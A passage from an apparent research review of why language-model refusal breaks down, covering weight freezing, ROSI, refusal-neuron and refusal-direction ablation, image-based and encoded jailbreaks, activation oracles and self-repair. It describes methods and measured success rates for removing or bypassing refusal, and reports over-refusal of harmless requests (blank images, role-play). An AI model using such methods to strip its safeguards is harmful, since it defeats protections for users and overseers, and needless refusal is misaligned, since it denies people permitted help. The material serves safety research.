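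Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety would preserve refusal when a chat model was fine-tuned on a few harmless examples. With nothing frozen, compliance with harmful requests rose to between 91% and 94% in the two larger of their three runs. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, starting from those most important for safety, it still rose to between 85% and 89%. This counts against the idea that refusal fails only when the weights it depends on are damaged. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. If so, refusal could still depend on a small part of the original network, but protecting that part wouldn't be enough to preserve it.

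### Strengthening refusal with a small change

A switch should work in both directions. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tested this with a method called rank-one safety injection (ROSI), which permanently strengthens refusal by a simple change to the weights. They find a refusal direction s of length 1 by the difference of means. Then they change every weight matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream:

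W' = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the change. The added matrix has rank one, so its output always lies along the direction s. For an input x, the component's output changes from Wx to Wx + α(w̄·x)s, where w̄·x is the average of the entries in Wx. For example, if the original output is (2, 1, 5), its average entry is about 2.67. With α = 0.3 and s = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the change adds 0.8s and gives (2.48, 1.64, 5).

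In nine chat models, the change raised the share of harmful requests that got a safe response. Yi 6B went from 81.3% to 99.5% and Llama 3.2 1B from 79.5% to 92.7%, while most of the others were already close to 100%. MMLU scores moved by less than one point. Compliance with harmless requests dropped mainly in the smallest models, falling from 98.6% to 91.4% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

Abu Shairah and colleagues then applied ROSI to four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models refuse so rarely that an ordinary difference of means gives a poor refusal direction. The experimenters therefore added an instruction to refuse harmful requests while they measured the direction, and left it out when they tested the modified model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a safe response:

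| Dolphin model | Before | After ROSI | After ROSI, direction found without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

All four models still answered at least 99% of harmless requests, so the push towards refusal did not simply make them refuse everything. Suppose a model refuses when some score rises above zero, and that after the developers' fine-tuning harmful requests score −1 and harmless ones −6. Adding 2 to every score makes the model refuse the harmful requests again, but not the harmless ones. The result suggests that the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they had stopped refusing the harmful ones.

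The last column shows that in three of the models, a direction found without the instruction made safety worse. The direction that worked may therefore represent obeying an instruction to refuse, which any model that follows instructions could do, rather than a remnant of the original switch from safety training. The Llama 3.1 8B model is better evidence for a remnant because its rate rose by 23 points even without the instruction.

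### Changing the wording without changing the decision

Liu and colleagues found a much smaller target than Wei and colleagues' 3% of weights when they identified 50 of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B. To find them, they ran the model on a harmful request and on a slightly altered version that disrupted the model's recognition of the key word. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activity by how strongly that neuron pushes the logit gap, and kept the neurons with the highest products. On 200 new requests, disabling these 50 neurons shrank the gap by 57%, while disabling 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%.

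Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual recall, mathematics, code and several other behaviours, and in most cases disabling the top 50 neurons had no effect. Even disabling 200 neurons linked to factual recall changed at most one answer in 16. The only other behaviour that depended on so few neurons was how the model responds to a user's false statement, which later training also shapes. This contrast supports the view that refusal depends on a small part of the network, though the method suits behaviours that the first token determines. The first token doesn't determine the answer to a mathematics problem, so the lack of effect there is less informative.

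But disabling the 50 neurons rarely made the model comply. In a test with 520 harmful requests, this changed the form of the response in 80% of cases. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning, for example that the request was illegal and unethical, and went on to discuss the legal consequences. Another 96 responses became hedged or unclear. Only three complied, and all three included disclaimers.

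These neurons therefore seem to control how the model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. The logit gap could not show this, because it compares refusing openings with complying ones, and a warning may begin with neither. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warnings come from pretraining and that many parts of the network support them, since the warnings survived the removal of 500 neurons.

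This result is hard to reconcile with a smaller test in the same paper, in which disabling 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into answers labeled compliant. That test used only the first 60 tokens of each answer and may have counted any answer without a stock refusal as compliant, including a warning. If the 12 answers really did comply, the neurons control more than wording. The larger test is more reliable because it put warnings in a separate category.

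A summary of the study by Unit 42, the research group at the security company where Liu and colleagues work, describes refusal as a thin layer that an attacker could disable. It gives the 80% figure but not the three compliant answers in 520, so readers could easily mistake a change of wording for a loss of safety.

Disabling parts of a network can change the wording of a model's answer without removing the knowledge behind it. In a harmless example, Liu and colleagues disabled ten neurons in Qwen 3.5 2B and asked it to confirm that London is the capital of France. The model began by agreeing, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B, where removing a set of features at a late layer turned first-person refusals into third-person warnings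 about the danger of the request.

Recognising harm, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal may thus be separate steps. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separable directions, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after its refusal has failed. In Qwen3-4B, the decision and the wording also seem to occupy different layers. Liu and colleagues disabled neurons in the last fifth of the network. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from components in the first half, which did make the model comply. This order fits the noise experiments, in which random vectors weakened refusal much less when added in later layers.

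The distinction also affects how reliable older results are. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the responses they counted may have been warnings. Arditi and colleagues used a classifier, so their results are less prone to this error.

### Which components and layers carry refusal

Beyond the late neurons that handle wording, refusal seems to depend on a sizable minority of the network's components. Siu and colleagues started with every component before their chosen layer and excluded those they could leave unmodified with little loss of effect. Removing the refusal direction from only the remaining 28% to 48% reproduced between 88% and 101% of the full effect on compliance.

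Removing the direction from only the discarded components produced almost no compliance in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, but 18% compliance in Mistral and 35% in Qwen3-4B. Mistral and Qwen3-4B therefore seem to hold some of the refusal signal in more than one place.

Siu and colleagues also report that about half the entries of the refusal direction carry the signal, which they take as further evidence of concentration. The entries they kept made up 51% to 54% of the total and accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. This is weak evidence, because the largest 55% of entries in a vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve would account for the same share. As a control, they rotated the direction at random and found that it hardly worked, but a rotated direction is no longer the refusal direction and would fail however its entries were distributed. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes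 the refusal vector it examines as dense, with only 1.9% of its total magnitude in the ten largest entries.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tried to add refusal to an unsafe model rather than remove it from a safe one. They copied in weights from a safety-trained model with the same architecture, then tested 100 harmful requests that the safe model refused and the unsafe one had answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the unsafe model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The MLP weights also caused over-refusal. With them, the model declined 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them.

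No small group of layers was enough to restore most refusals. Zong and colleagues emphasise layers 8 to 11, which their search selected first in all six combinations of model and test. But the MLP weights of those layers restored only 13 refusals in 100, and the next best group restored 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. Copying the entire second half of the network restored more refusals than copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. The effects of the groups also weren't additive. Six groups together restored 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced that to 61.

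Other studies locate refusal elsewhere:

- *C-ΔΘ* (2026) selected weights for making Llama 3.1 8B refuse particular kinds of request, and found most of them in the early layers and the last one, with few in the middle.
- *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component. Those that contributed most to refusal were in the last fifth of Llama and Qwen models but spread over the early and middle layers of Gemma.
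- *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) took the output of the strongest heads while a Llama model answered one request and inserted it while the model was refusing another, harmless one. Only 3 of 49 refusals turned into answers.

These studies disagree partly because they test different things. Copying weights shows which parts of the network can install refusal, removing parts shows which ones refusal needs, and measuring contributions shows which ones write the refusal signal. Refusal may be easy to disable at one point and still need much of the network to work, just as cutting one wire turns off a house's lights even though they also need a generator, a switch and bulbs.

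Models also differ, so a precise account of refusal in one is a poor guide to another. When Liu and colleagues disabled the top 50 neurons in models from several families, the logit gap shrank by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

### How one direction can be present in many layers

If so many components contribute, refusal might seem too widespread for a single direction to control. This argument appears in a 2026 layer-by-layer replication of the Arditi experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The replication removed each layer's own refusal direction from that layer, then repeated the test without changing the layer whose direction had the strongest effect. The model complied about equally often both times. The replication's conclusion was that refusal is redundant across layers and no single layer is necessary.

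A direction and a layer are different kinds of thing, though, and a behaviour can depend on one direction and many layers at once. The residual stream is a running sum, so the activation at layer L is the token's embedding e plus the outputs o₁, o₂ and so on of all the layers before it. Its component along the refusal direction r is a sum as well:

h_L · r = e · r + o₁ · r + o₂ · r + … + o_L · r

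Refusal can depend on a single direction, r, even when many layers contribute to it and no single layer is necessary. Suppose that the embedding contributes nothing, that ten layers each add 0.5 along r, and that the model refuses when the total exceeds 3. Disabling any one layer lowers the total from 5 to 4.5, and disabling three lowers it to 3.5, so the model still refuses. But removing the component along r after the last of these layers leaves zero, and the model complies.

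This also explains why researchers can find a refusal direction in nearly every layer past a certain depth. Later layers carry the signal in the running sum even if they add nothing to it, so finding it in 20 layers is not evidence of 20 independent copies.

For the same reason, sparing one layer in the replication was a weak test of redundancy. Any refusal signal the spared layer let through passed to the next layer, where the experimenter removed that layer's own refusal direction. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, this would erase most of the signal even if the spared layer had been its only source. A better test would disable one layer's contribution and leave every other layer untouched. Zong and colleagues found that single groups of layers had small effects, and *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found the same for single heads. These results are stronger evidence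 that refusal has many sources.

Most of these results would fit the original finding if refusal had many sources that all acted through one channel. But at least one model may have no such channel. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a refusal direction measured at the end of the request turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one measured at the end of the model's reasoning turned none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

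The difference of means may have missed a direction that another method would find. A model that reasons before it answers may also reconsider the request many times and so depend less on any one signal. Researchers disagree about the number of directions even in ordinary chat models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct ones for different kinds of refusal. But GPT-OSS-20B shows that safety training does not always produce a single removable direction.

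### Why a small mechanism is hard to hit by accident

Almost all the experiments that support a small mechanism target it deliberately. Researchers first locate a direction or a set of weights and then remove it, and the model stays competent because they have chosen something its other abilities hardly depend on. Noise doesn't target any particular part of the network, so it should be less likely to disrupt a small mechanism than a large one.

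Suppose the refusal signal is a tenth as long as the whole activation, in a model with 4,096 entries per activation. A noise vector as long as the activation typically has a component along the refusal direction that is one sixty-fourth of its length, so it would raise or lower the signal by about 16%. Normalisation would then weaken every signal in the activation, including refusal, by 29%. Neither effect is specific to refusal. The switch is also not obviously close to its threshold, since the logit gap of 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B is wide. However, that figure is an average over several openings, and the gap between the two most likely openings may be smaller.

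When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of weights at random, safety declined noticeably, but average accuracy on the ordinary tests also fell below 0.5. Removing the safety-critical weights came much closer to producing a competent model that had stopped refusing.

Noise could plausibly stop refusal without directly disturbing the refusal direction, by disrupting the earlier components that detect harm and produce the refusal signal, or the later ones that respond to it. But the same noise also disrupts the components that do arithmetic and recall facts. A small mechanism therefore explains why refusal fails first only if it has an additional weakness, such as a lack of backup or a poor response to activations that didn't occur in training.

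## The view that safety training covers too few kinds of input

Refusal might also fail because the model never learned to refuse under the conditions that a perturbation creates. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including many languages, code, transcripts and misspelled forum posts. Safety training covers a far narrower range, mostly requests typed in a chat format. If a request arrives in some other form, the model may still understand it because of its pretraining, but it may not refuse, because it learned to refuse only requests in the usual form.

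On this view, the refusal mechanism could be large, redundant and reliable for every input that resembles the safety data, and still fail on inputs that don't. The view also explains why the answers stay fluent and relevant. A chat model by default answers any input it understands, and it has learned to refuse only in particular cases. If this view is right, the variety of the safety data matters more than the amount, because a million more typed requests would do little to make the model refuse requests that arrive in another form.

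### Mismatched generalization

The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which called it mismatched generalization. It occurs when an input lies outside the range of safety training but inside the range that pretraining taught the model to handle. If the input lies outside both, the model fails to understand it. The paper distinguishes mismatched generalization from competing objectives, where a request makes a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe.

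Larger models could therefore have more gaps, because they understand more kinds of input. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests written in an unfamiliar encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with none of them, and about half of its answers were unclear because it could not reliably read the encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 9% of the requests.

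That 9% is only three of the 32 requests, and GPT-4 also complied with one of them in plain English. It refused 88% of the encoded requests, so refusal mostly generalised to the unfamiliar form. The paper's much higher compliance rates come from tests that also changed other things, so they don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar input. OpenAI had not published its safety data, so the researchers could only infer that it contained no encoded requests.

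Later work still treats the hypothesis as plausible. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to explain further failures of refusal. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, found a 47-point gap between categories in its tests of resistance to attack, but only a 13.6-point gap in its tests of general robustness to unfamiliar inputs. It compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. The 47-point gap could also arise because some attacks are harder to resist than others.

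### A safety boundary in activation space

Mismatched generalization concerns inputs, but noise and steering act on activations. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) apply a version of the idea to activations. They recorded the last token's activation at each layer of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 32,507 requests. Of these, 20,000 were harmless, 8,556 were plain harmful requests, and 3,951 were harmful requests altered to get past refusal.

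The plain harmful requests formed a cluster at each layer, and most of the altered ones lay outside it. Gao and colleagues drew a ball just large enough to hold 80% of the plain requests, and it held less than 40% of the altered ones. They call the edge of this region the safety boundary and propose that the model becomes less sensitive to harm beyond it.

To test this, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful requests by increasing distances in random directions. With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. Refusals fell as the distance grew, mostly within a narrow range. The researchers take the distance at which refusals fell most steeply as an estimate of where the boundary lies, and this distance was greater in deeper layers.

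If a model refuses only when its activation lies inside a closed region, untargeted noise could stop refusal without opposing the refusal direction, because almost any large enough shift would move the activation out of the region. In thousands of dimensions, a random shift is nearly perpendicular to the line from the region's centre to the activation, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new distance from the centre is about √(d² + t²), where d is the old distance and t is the length of the shift. For example, a random shift of 8 units would move an activation from 6 units to about 10 units from the centre, which is outside the region if the boundary is at 9. If refusal instead depended on a threshold along one direction, about half of all random shifts would strengthen the refusal signal and half would weaken it.

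The evidence for such a boundary has several weaknesses. Gao and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so the steep fall could partly be due to the model starting to produce nonsense. In one series of examples, the model complied after a moderate shift, refused after a larger one and complied again after an even larger one, which a clean boundary would not produce. Activations also tend to be longer in deeper layers, so a shift of fixed length disturbs them less. This alone could explain why the boundary seems to widen with depth.

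Vicuna is also a strange choice for studying the limits of safety training, because its developers fine-tuned it without any dedicated safety stage. In another test by the same group, it refused only 88% of plain harmful requests.

Gao and colleagues built a defence on the same idea, and its results are better evidence for this view. At a few layers, the defence pulls unusually large or small entries of an activation back towards the average entry. On Vicuna-7B, it raised refusal rates for four kinds of altered request from 4–30% to 44–100%. Competence changed little, with a judge's average rating of ordinary answers staying at about 3.3 out of 5. But Gao and colleagues chose the layers and strengths that gave the most refusals, so the defence may push the model towards refusal in some way other than by returning activations to their usual range.

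### Requests that arrive as images

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, allow a more natural test of this view. A network called a vision encoder turns an image into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text tokens. Developers often add the encoder to a language model that has already had safety training on text. They then train the combined model to understand images, but may not train it as thoroughly to refuse harmful requests made through images.

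In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) used two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, to compare requests that included an image with versions that replaced the image with a written caption. They trained a linear classifier on the models' activations for the text versions to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the middle layers, the classifier was about 90% accurate on new text requests but only about 60% accurate on the image versions. It labelled about 70% of the harmful image requests as safe, which accounted for most of its errors on the image versions.

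The activations of image requests also formed a separate group from those of text requests, as the coverage explanation predicts. But they had shifted towards the activations of harmless text, and the model complied more often when this shift was larger. Unfamiliarity is therefore not the only possible cause of the compliance. The images may also have weakened the kind of signal that researchers measure with a refusal direction.

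Zou and colleagues trained a classifier on the image requests themselves, and it reached only about 65%. If images had only moved the activations to a new region, a classifier trained in that region should have done better. The two models may have partly failed to recognise that the requests were harmful, which would be a gap in competence as well as in refusal.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found more evidence that models recognise harmful requests. It measured how strongly the activation at each layer favoured refusal words such as "sorry". This signal was weaker and peaked later when images conveyed the harmful request indirectly, and models tended to comply more when the peak came later. Even so, on two image tests with LLaVA, a random harmful request had a stronger signal than a random harmless one 99.7% and 84.6% of the time. Other differences between the harmful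 and harmless test sets, such as the style of the pictures, could explain some of this separation.

Newer models have a smaller gap in refusal rates between text and images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 472 harmful requests in several forms. The table shows how often each model refused a typed request, the same request written inside an image, and a harmful picture on the same subject. Both kinds of image were accompanied by a neutral typed question.

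| Model | Typed request | Writing in an image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91% | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 86% | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 98% | 98% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 99% | 94% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92% | 89% | 58% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 91% | 87% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 100% | 89% |
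| GLM-4.1V 9B, reasoning | 79% | 62% | 10% |

In seven of the ten models, putting the request in an image lowered refusal by less than five points or raised it. In the other three, refusal fell by 12 to 18 points. Li and colleagues chose requests that models usually refuse when typed, which tends to exaggerate any drop. Refusal therefore largely extends to text in images, though the results don't show whether developers trained for this or it followed from models getting better at reading images.

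Harmful pictures produced a much larger drop, with refusal averaging 65% compared with 93% for typed requests. Part of this drop may occur because pictures convey requests less precisely than sentences do, rather than because pictures are unfamiliar. The model then has less evidence of what the user wants, and an answer that counts as compliance may be less harmful.

Li and colleagues also searched each model for neurons that contribute to refusing typed requests. They found between 48 and 130 per model, and disabling them lowered refusal of harmful pictures by about 20 points on average. A similar search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures found at most nine per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. The coverage and small-mechanism explanations may therefore both apply. A model could have one main refusal mechanism, learned from text, which an image activates only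 when the model extracts something similar to a written request from it.

Some unusual forms of input make models refuse more. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to typed requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but did not rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Refusals of plainly neutral requests barely changed in three of the four models. The blank image also reduced compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points, except in two open models, where compliance increased.

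An open Qwen model refused 54% of the borderline requests without an image and 86% with a large blank image. When Zhang and colleagues instead added about as many tokens of neutral text, the refusal rate stayed at 54%, so the extra length of the input does not explain the increase.

A supporter of the coverage explanation could reply that developers had trained these models on harmful requests with images attached, which made the models more cautious when a request included an image. This may be true, but the commercial models' training data is private. The explanation would also become impossible to refute if researchers decided whether safety training had covered a form of input only after seeing whether the model refused. They could avoid this by using a model with public safety data, such as Olmo 3, and checking which forms the data includes before testing refusal.

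### Activation oracles

Another model's activations are an even less familiar form of input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can use such an oracle to investigate what a target model represents internally. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle tried to name the word.

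An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the experimenters add an activation from the target model, rescaled to the length of the activation already there. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a target's instructions, classifying text and predicting nearby words. They describe no training in refusing harmful requests that arrive as activations. The oracles were therefore trained extensively to answer from activations but apparently not to refuse, which is the mismatch the coverage explanation describes.

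*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?*, a small study from 2026, gave harmful requests to an oracle made from Qwen3-8B, either as activations or as text. The oracle's average compliance score was about 37% for activations and 12.7% for text. The fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

The true difference is probably smaller. The 37% is the best result among many conditions, and the judge model gave full marks to some vague or off-topic answers.

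The result would support the coverage explanation if the activations carried the request in an unfamiliar format and the oracle worked out what it was and answered without refusing. But the target may instead have computed part of a harmful answer before it refused, and the oracle may have put that content into words. The result would then mainly concern what a model represents while refusing.

### The problem of text inversion

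The two readings are hard to separate because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text behind an activation and answers from that text. The oracle and the target were versions of the same model and had much the same knowledge, so an answer the oracle composed after reconstructing the request could look just like one it read from the target's activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested inversion by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then having a language model answer questions using only the reconstruction. On half of the tasks in one set, this did as well as reading the activations directly. The input text could partly explain success on the rest.

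Some tests rule out inversion by using questions whose answers are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each target only a person's name. For the open models, trained oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. An oracle based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can therefore read some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

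*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found still weaker abilities in oracles. On three tasks where inversion could not help, the Qwen3 oracles did no better than chance or only slightly better. In one task, the oracle had to state the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of the answer, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

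Part of that failure may come from how researchers scored the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that these oracles tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. On one such task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but when a random positive case was compared with a random negative one, it favored "yes" over "no" more strongly for the positive case 83% of the time. The activations therefore gave the oracle more information than its final answers showed.

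On balance, these results favour the unfamiliar-format explanation. An oracle that struggles to read a single number from a target's activations is unlikely to read out several detailed paragraphs, but it could write them itself once it had reconstructed the request. A more direct test would be to teach a target some invented, harmless facts and train it to refuse to discuss them. An oracle that did not know the facts could state them only by reading them from the target's activations.

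Even if the unfamiliar format explains the failure to refuse, there are two possible causes. The oracle may not have learned to refuse requests in this format, or the added vectors may have disrupted refusal as noise does. Each vector has the same norm as the activation it is added to, which makes its relative size about the same as that of the noise in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Adding random vectors of that norm while the oracle reads the request as text would help separate these causes.

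### Why competence should survive unfamiliar activations

Mismatched generalization, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt define it, requires an input that the model's broader training covered. An encoded request meets this condition if the encoding is common on the internet. Images and injected activations meet a version of this condition, because developers trained the models to use them. Random noise does not meet it, because pretraining does not normally include activations with large random vectors added. The model therefore has no more direct training in staying competent under noise than in refusing under it.

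A possible answer is that varied training produces general robustness. During pretraining, each layer processes activations from trillions of tokens of very different text. This may make the computations for grammar and facts tolerant of disturbance, while refusal stays accurate only in the narrower conditions where the model learned it. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim that needs an explanation of how varied text would protect against noise.

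The evidence from later training is mixed. Models usually keep answering helpfully when perturbed, even though they learn to do so as late as they learn to refuse. But only a small share of the prompts in this training concern safety, so the examples of helpful answers are probably more varied as well as more numerous. That variety could explain why helpfulness survives perturbation better than refusal does.

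Researchers could test the effect of variety separately from the subject of safety by teaching two copies of a model a harmless habit, such as ending every answer about birds with a rhyme. Both copies would see the same number of examples, but one would see only short typed questions, while the other would also see letters, tables, transcripts and several languages. If the second copy kept the habit under stronger noise than the first did, variety itself would help a trained habit withstand noise.

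### Does random noise count as a new kind of input?

Adding noise to a model's activations leaves the words of the request unchanged, so in one sense the input is still familiar. Whether the noisy activations are off-distribution depends on how one measures their difference from earlier ones, because activations have thousands of dimensions and almost never repeat exactly.

A reasonable way to judge whether a perturbed activation counts as a new kind of input is to measure how far it has moved in directions where normal activations hardly vary. Suppose that nearly all normal variation at some layer lies in 400 of 4,096 dimensions. On average, a random vector has about 90% of its squared length outside those 400 dimensions. Noise as long as the activation would therefore produce something very unlike a normal activation, even if it barely changed the part that represents the request. By this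 measure, strong noise counts as a new kind of input.

But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole cause, because random vectors produce unfamiliar activations in late layers too, yet weaken refusal much less there. Gaps in safety training also can't explain why noise makes base models give more harmful answers, since base models have had no safety training.

### What the explanation predicts about wider training

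If refusal fails because safety training left out some form of input, adding harmful requests in that form to the training should restore refusal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found an early example in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appeared to have trained to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused every harmful role-play request in their tests, while GPT-4 answered some. However, Claude still complied with harmful requests in other unusual forms.

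Claude also refused a harmless request in the role-play form. It seems to have learned to refuse requests because of their form as well as their harm. Safety training that covers more forms would therefore also need to include harmless requests in each new form, so that the form alone does not predict refusal.

Whether safety training on some kinds of input protects against others depends on what the inputs have in common. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) studies models trained on trick questions with varied wording, and analyses when the benefit carries over to harmful requests in new wording. Its mathematical guarantee covers only new wordings that vary in the same ways as the training questions.

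A simple example shows why. Say that a model refuses when this score is above 2:

score = 4m + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃

Here m is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The n values describe the request's form, such as its language or layout, and the w values are weights that training adjusts. If training varies n₁ and n₂ independently of harm, it pushes w₁ and w₂ towards zero, because relying on them causes mistakes. If n₃ is always 0 in training, nothing corrects w₃, which might be −3. The model then refuses a harmful request in a familiar form, which scores 4, but answers the same request with n₃ = 1, which scores 1. More examples that vary only n₁ and n₂ would not correct w₃.

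Making models larger would not close such gaps either. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. If the coverage explanation is right, a model needs safety training for each new kind of input it learns to understand.

For noise, the closest matching training would be safety training on perturbed activations. A more revealing test would be to train two copies of a model on the same number of typed safety examples, make one copy's examples much more varied in form, and then add the same noise to both copies. If the copy trained on varied examples kept refusing at higher noise strengths, then broad safety training would protect even against disturbances it never included. If only training on perturbed activations helped, the coverage explanation would hold in a narrower form, in which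 each kind of disturbance needs its own training.

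## The view that competence is stored redundantly and repaired

Arithmetic and factual recall mostly hold up at noise strengths that already weaken refusal. Gaps in safety training could explain why refusal fails under noise, but not why these abilities survive it. According to the redundancy explanation, competence is unusually durable because pretraining gives it backup, while refusal is about as easy to break as any computation without backup.

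### Five routes to a fact and one to a refusal

A model might recall a fact through five separate routes, any one of which can produce the right word. If noise independently disables each route 30% of the time, all five fail together about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so the model still recalls the fact about 99.8% of the time. A refusal that depends on a single route with the same failure rate still occurs 70% of the time.

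The gap widens when a task has several steps. A ten-step mathematics solution stays correct about 98% of the time if each step has five routes, compared with 3% if each step has only one. Redundancy could therefore explain why chains of reasoning survive noise, which is the hardest result to explain with the idea that refusal simply has a narrow margin.

Real routes are not independent, though. They all read from the same residual stream, so noise there reaches all of them, and they rely on the same early layers to interpret the question. Say that noise corrupts something all five routes need 20% of the time, and otherwise disables each route with probability 12.5%. Each route still fails 30% of the time overall, but the fact now survives only 80% of the time, so two-thirds of the advantage that five independent routes had over a single route is gone. Redundancy therefore protects a network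 much better against damage to one part than against damage to something the parts share. Added noise often damages what is shared, but most of the evidence for redundancy comes from removing single parts.

### Removing one layer's contribution

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt, removing the layer's contribution to the answer. They then measured how much each later layer added directly to the logit of the token the model had originally ranked first.

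When a layer was removed, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less. Together, these two effects restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Removing early layers did a lot of damage because later layers depend on their output, even though early layers contribute little to the answer directly.

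DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Dropout had been one proposed cause of this kind of repair, so the repair in this model must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such losses.

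*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect in ordinary text and removed single attention heads rather than whole layers. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The paper found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mainly for heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, the network repaired almost nothing on some tokens and overcorrected on others, so that the correct token's logit rose.

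Part of this repair comes from the normalisation just before the model computes its logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone repairs 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

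Added noise has the opposite effect because it lengthens the stream, so this form of repair can't explain why competence survives noise or large steering vectors.

In the other mechanism, later neurons partly erase what earlier components have written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. On any one token, a few neurons accounted for much of this repair, but they differed from token to token. In a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

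### Spare parts or released opposition

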